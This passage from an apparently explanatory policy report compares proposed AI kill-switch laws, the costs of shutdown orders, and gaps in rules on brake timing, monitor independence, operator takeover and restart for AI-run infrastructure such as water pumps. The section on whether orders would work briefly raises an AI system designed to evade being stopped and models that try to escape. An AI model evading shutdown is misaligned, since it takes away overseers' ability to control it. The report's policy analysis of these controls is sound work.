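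The cost of a shutdown grows with the number of customers. If customers pay $50 billion a year for a model, and it is worth at least that much to them, a full shutdown costs them at least $137 million a day. That exceeds the economic damage that would count as a covered incident, so shutting down the whole model for a day to prevent another $100 million of damage would do more economic harm than good. Disabling one capability or blocking a few accounts might prevent the same damage at a much lower cost.

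Supporters can point to the bill's graduated measures and to the Secretary's duty to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. But that duty doesn't cover emergency orders. An order has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the bill doesn't mention the harm that the order itself might do. A simple amendment could add disruption to that test. The suggested move to an earlier version of the model is also risky for infrastructure, because that version may never have been tested on the town's pumps.

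Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. Each proposal gives a different answer:

| Proposal | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
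| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When the developer chooses |
| UK amendment (Sobel) | A government minister | When an AI poses a catastrophic risk |
| California report | State officials | When the company refuses to act |

If several of these became law, Washington could order a developer to disable one capability while California ordered a complete shutdown. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That would conflict with parts of California's plan, though Broadband Breakfast doesn't list shutdown orders among the duties the act would bar. In November one of the act's sponsors outlined a version that would keep state laws that are more protective.

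The government can stop a model even without a kill-switch law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led the company to disable both models for everyone. Lieu's bill would at least provide for notifying users, a deadline for review and a report to Congress. This is a fairly strong reply to the worry about authority, provided officials use the bill's procedure instead of export controls.

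An order to shut down an AI may not work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single off switch exists, because a powerful AI runs across many computers, and that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. An order to a developer also doesn't affect copies of a model that the developer doesn't control. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports criticism that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A minister could close a data centre in Britain, but the AI running a British town's pumps may be hosted in another country.

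These are good reasons not to rely on a national kill switch alone, but it could still be useful. Most incidents will involve a company that controls its own servers and a model that isn't trying to escape, and a shutdown order could work well in those cases.

### What no rule covers yet

None of the infrastructure or frontier-model rules above sets a numerical limit on how long a brake may take. Montana's draft allowed a reasonable time, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require action as soon as practicable. A 40-minute stop might satisfy either, even though the tank overflows in 30 minutes. A general AI law can't set one limit for water tanks, cars and power grids, but it could require each operator to calculate the process safety time and demonstrate that detection, decision, action and settling fit within it.

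The rules also set no limit on how many failures a monitor may miss, how often it may trip falsely, or the brake's probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508 sets target figures for conventional safety electronics, but none of the AI rules discussed here requires a water company to apply them to an AI's brake.

Laws and standards only partly address a brake's independence from the AI. The EU's condition for built-in limits is that the AI cannot override them, but a brake can meet it while using the same sensor and power supply as the AI and missing the same problems. TR 5469 describes separate non-AI safety functions but does not require them.

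Laws and standards don't require anyone to test whether a person can take over from an AI system in time. Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest because it names automation bias and requires a way to stop the system, but it doesn't require timed drills with the operators who will be on duty. The UN's rules for self-driving cars specify the warnings, a ten-second wait for the driver to respond, and an automatic stop if the driver doesn't, which shows that regulators can write this kind of requirement for a single type of machine.

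Some of the largest gaps concern what happens after an AI system is stopped. Only Montana's abandoned draft would have required operators to be able to keep a facility running without its AI. No rule covers hundreds of waterworks losing the same model at once, when many of them might need the same few engineers. The UK amendment sets conditions for restarting, but these apply to data centres. The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify how an order ends or what a company must fix before its model returns. Even if it did, a federal decision that the model was safe to restart would not establish that it was safe to let the model control a town's water pumps again.
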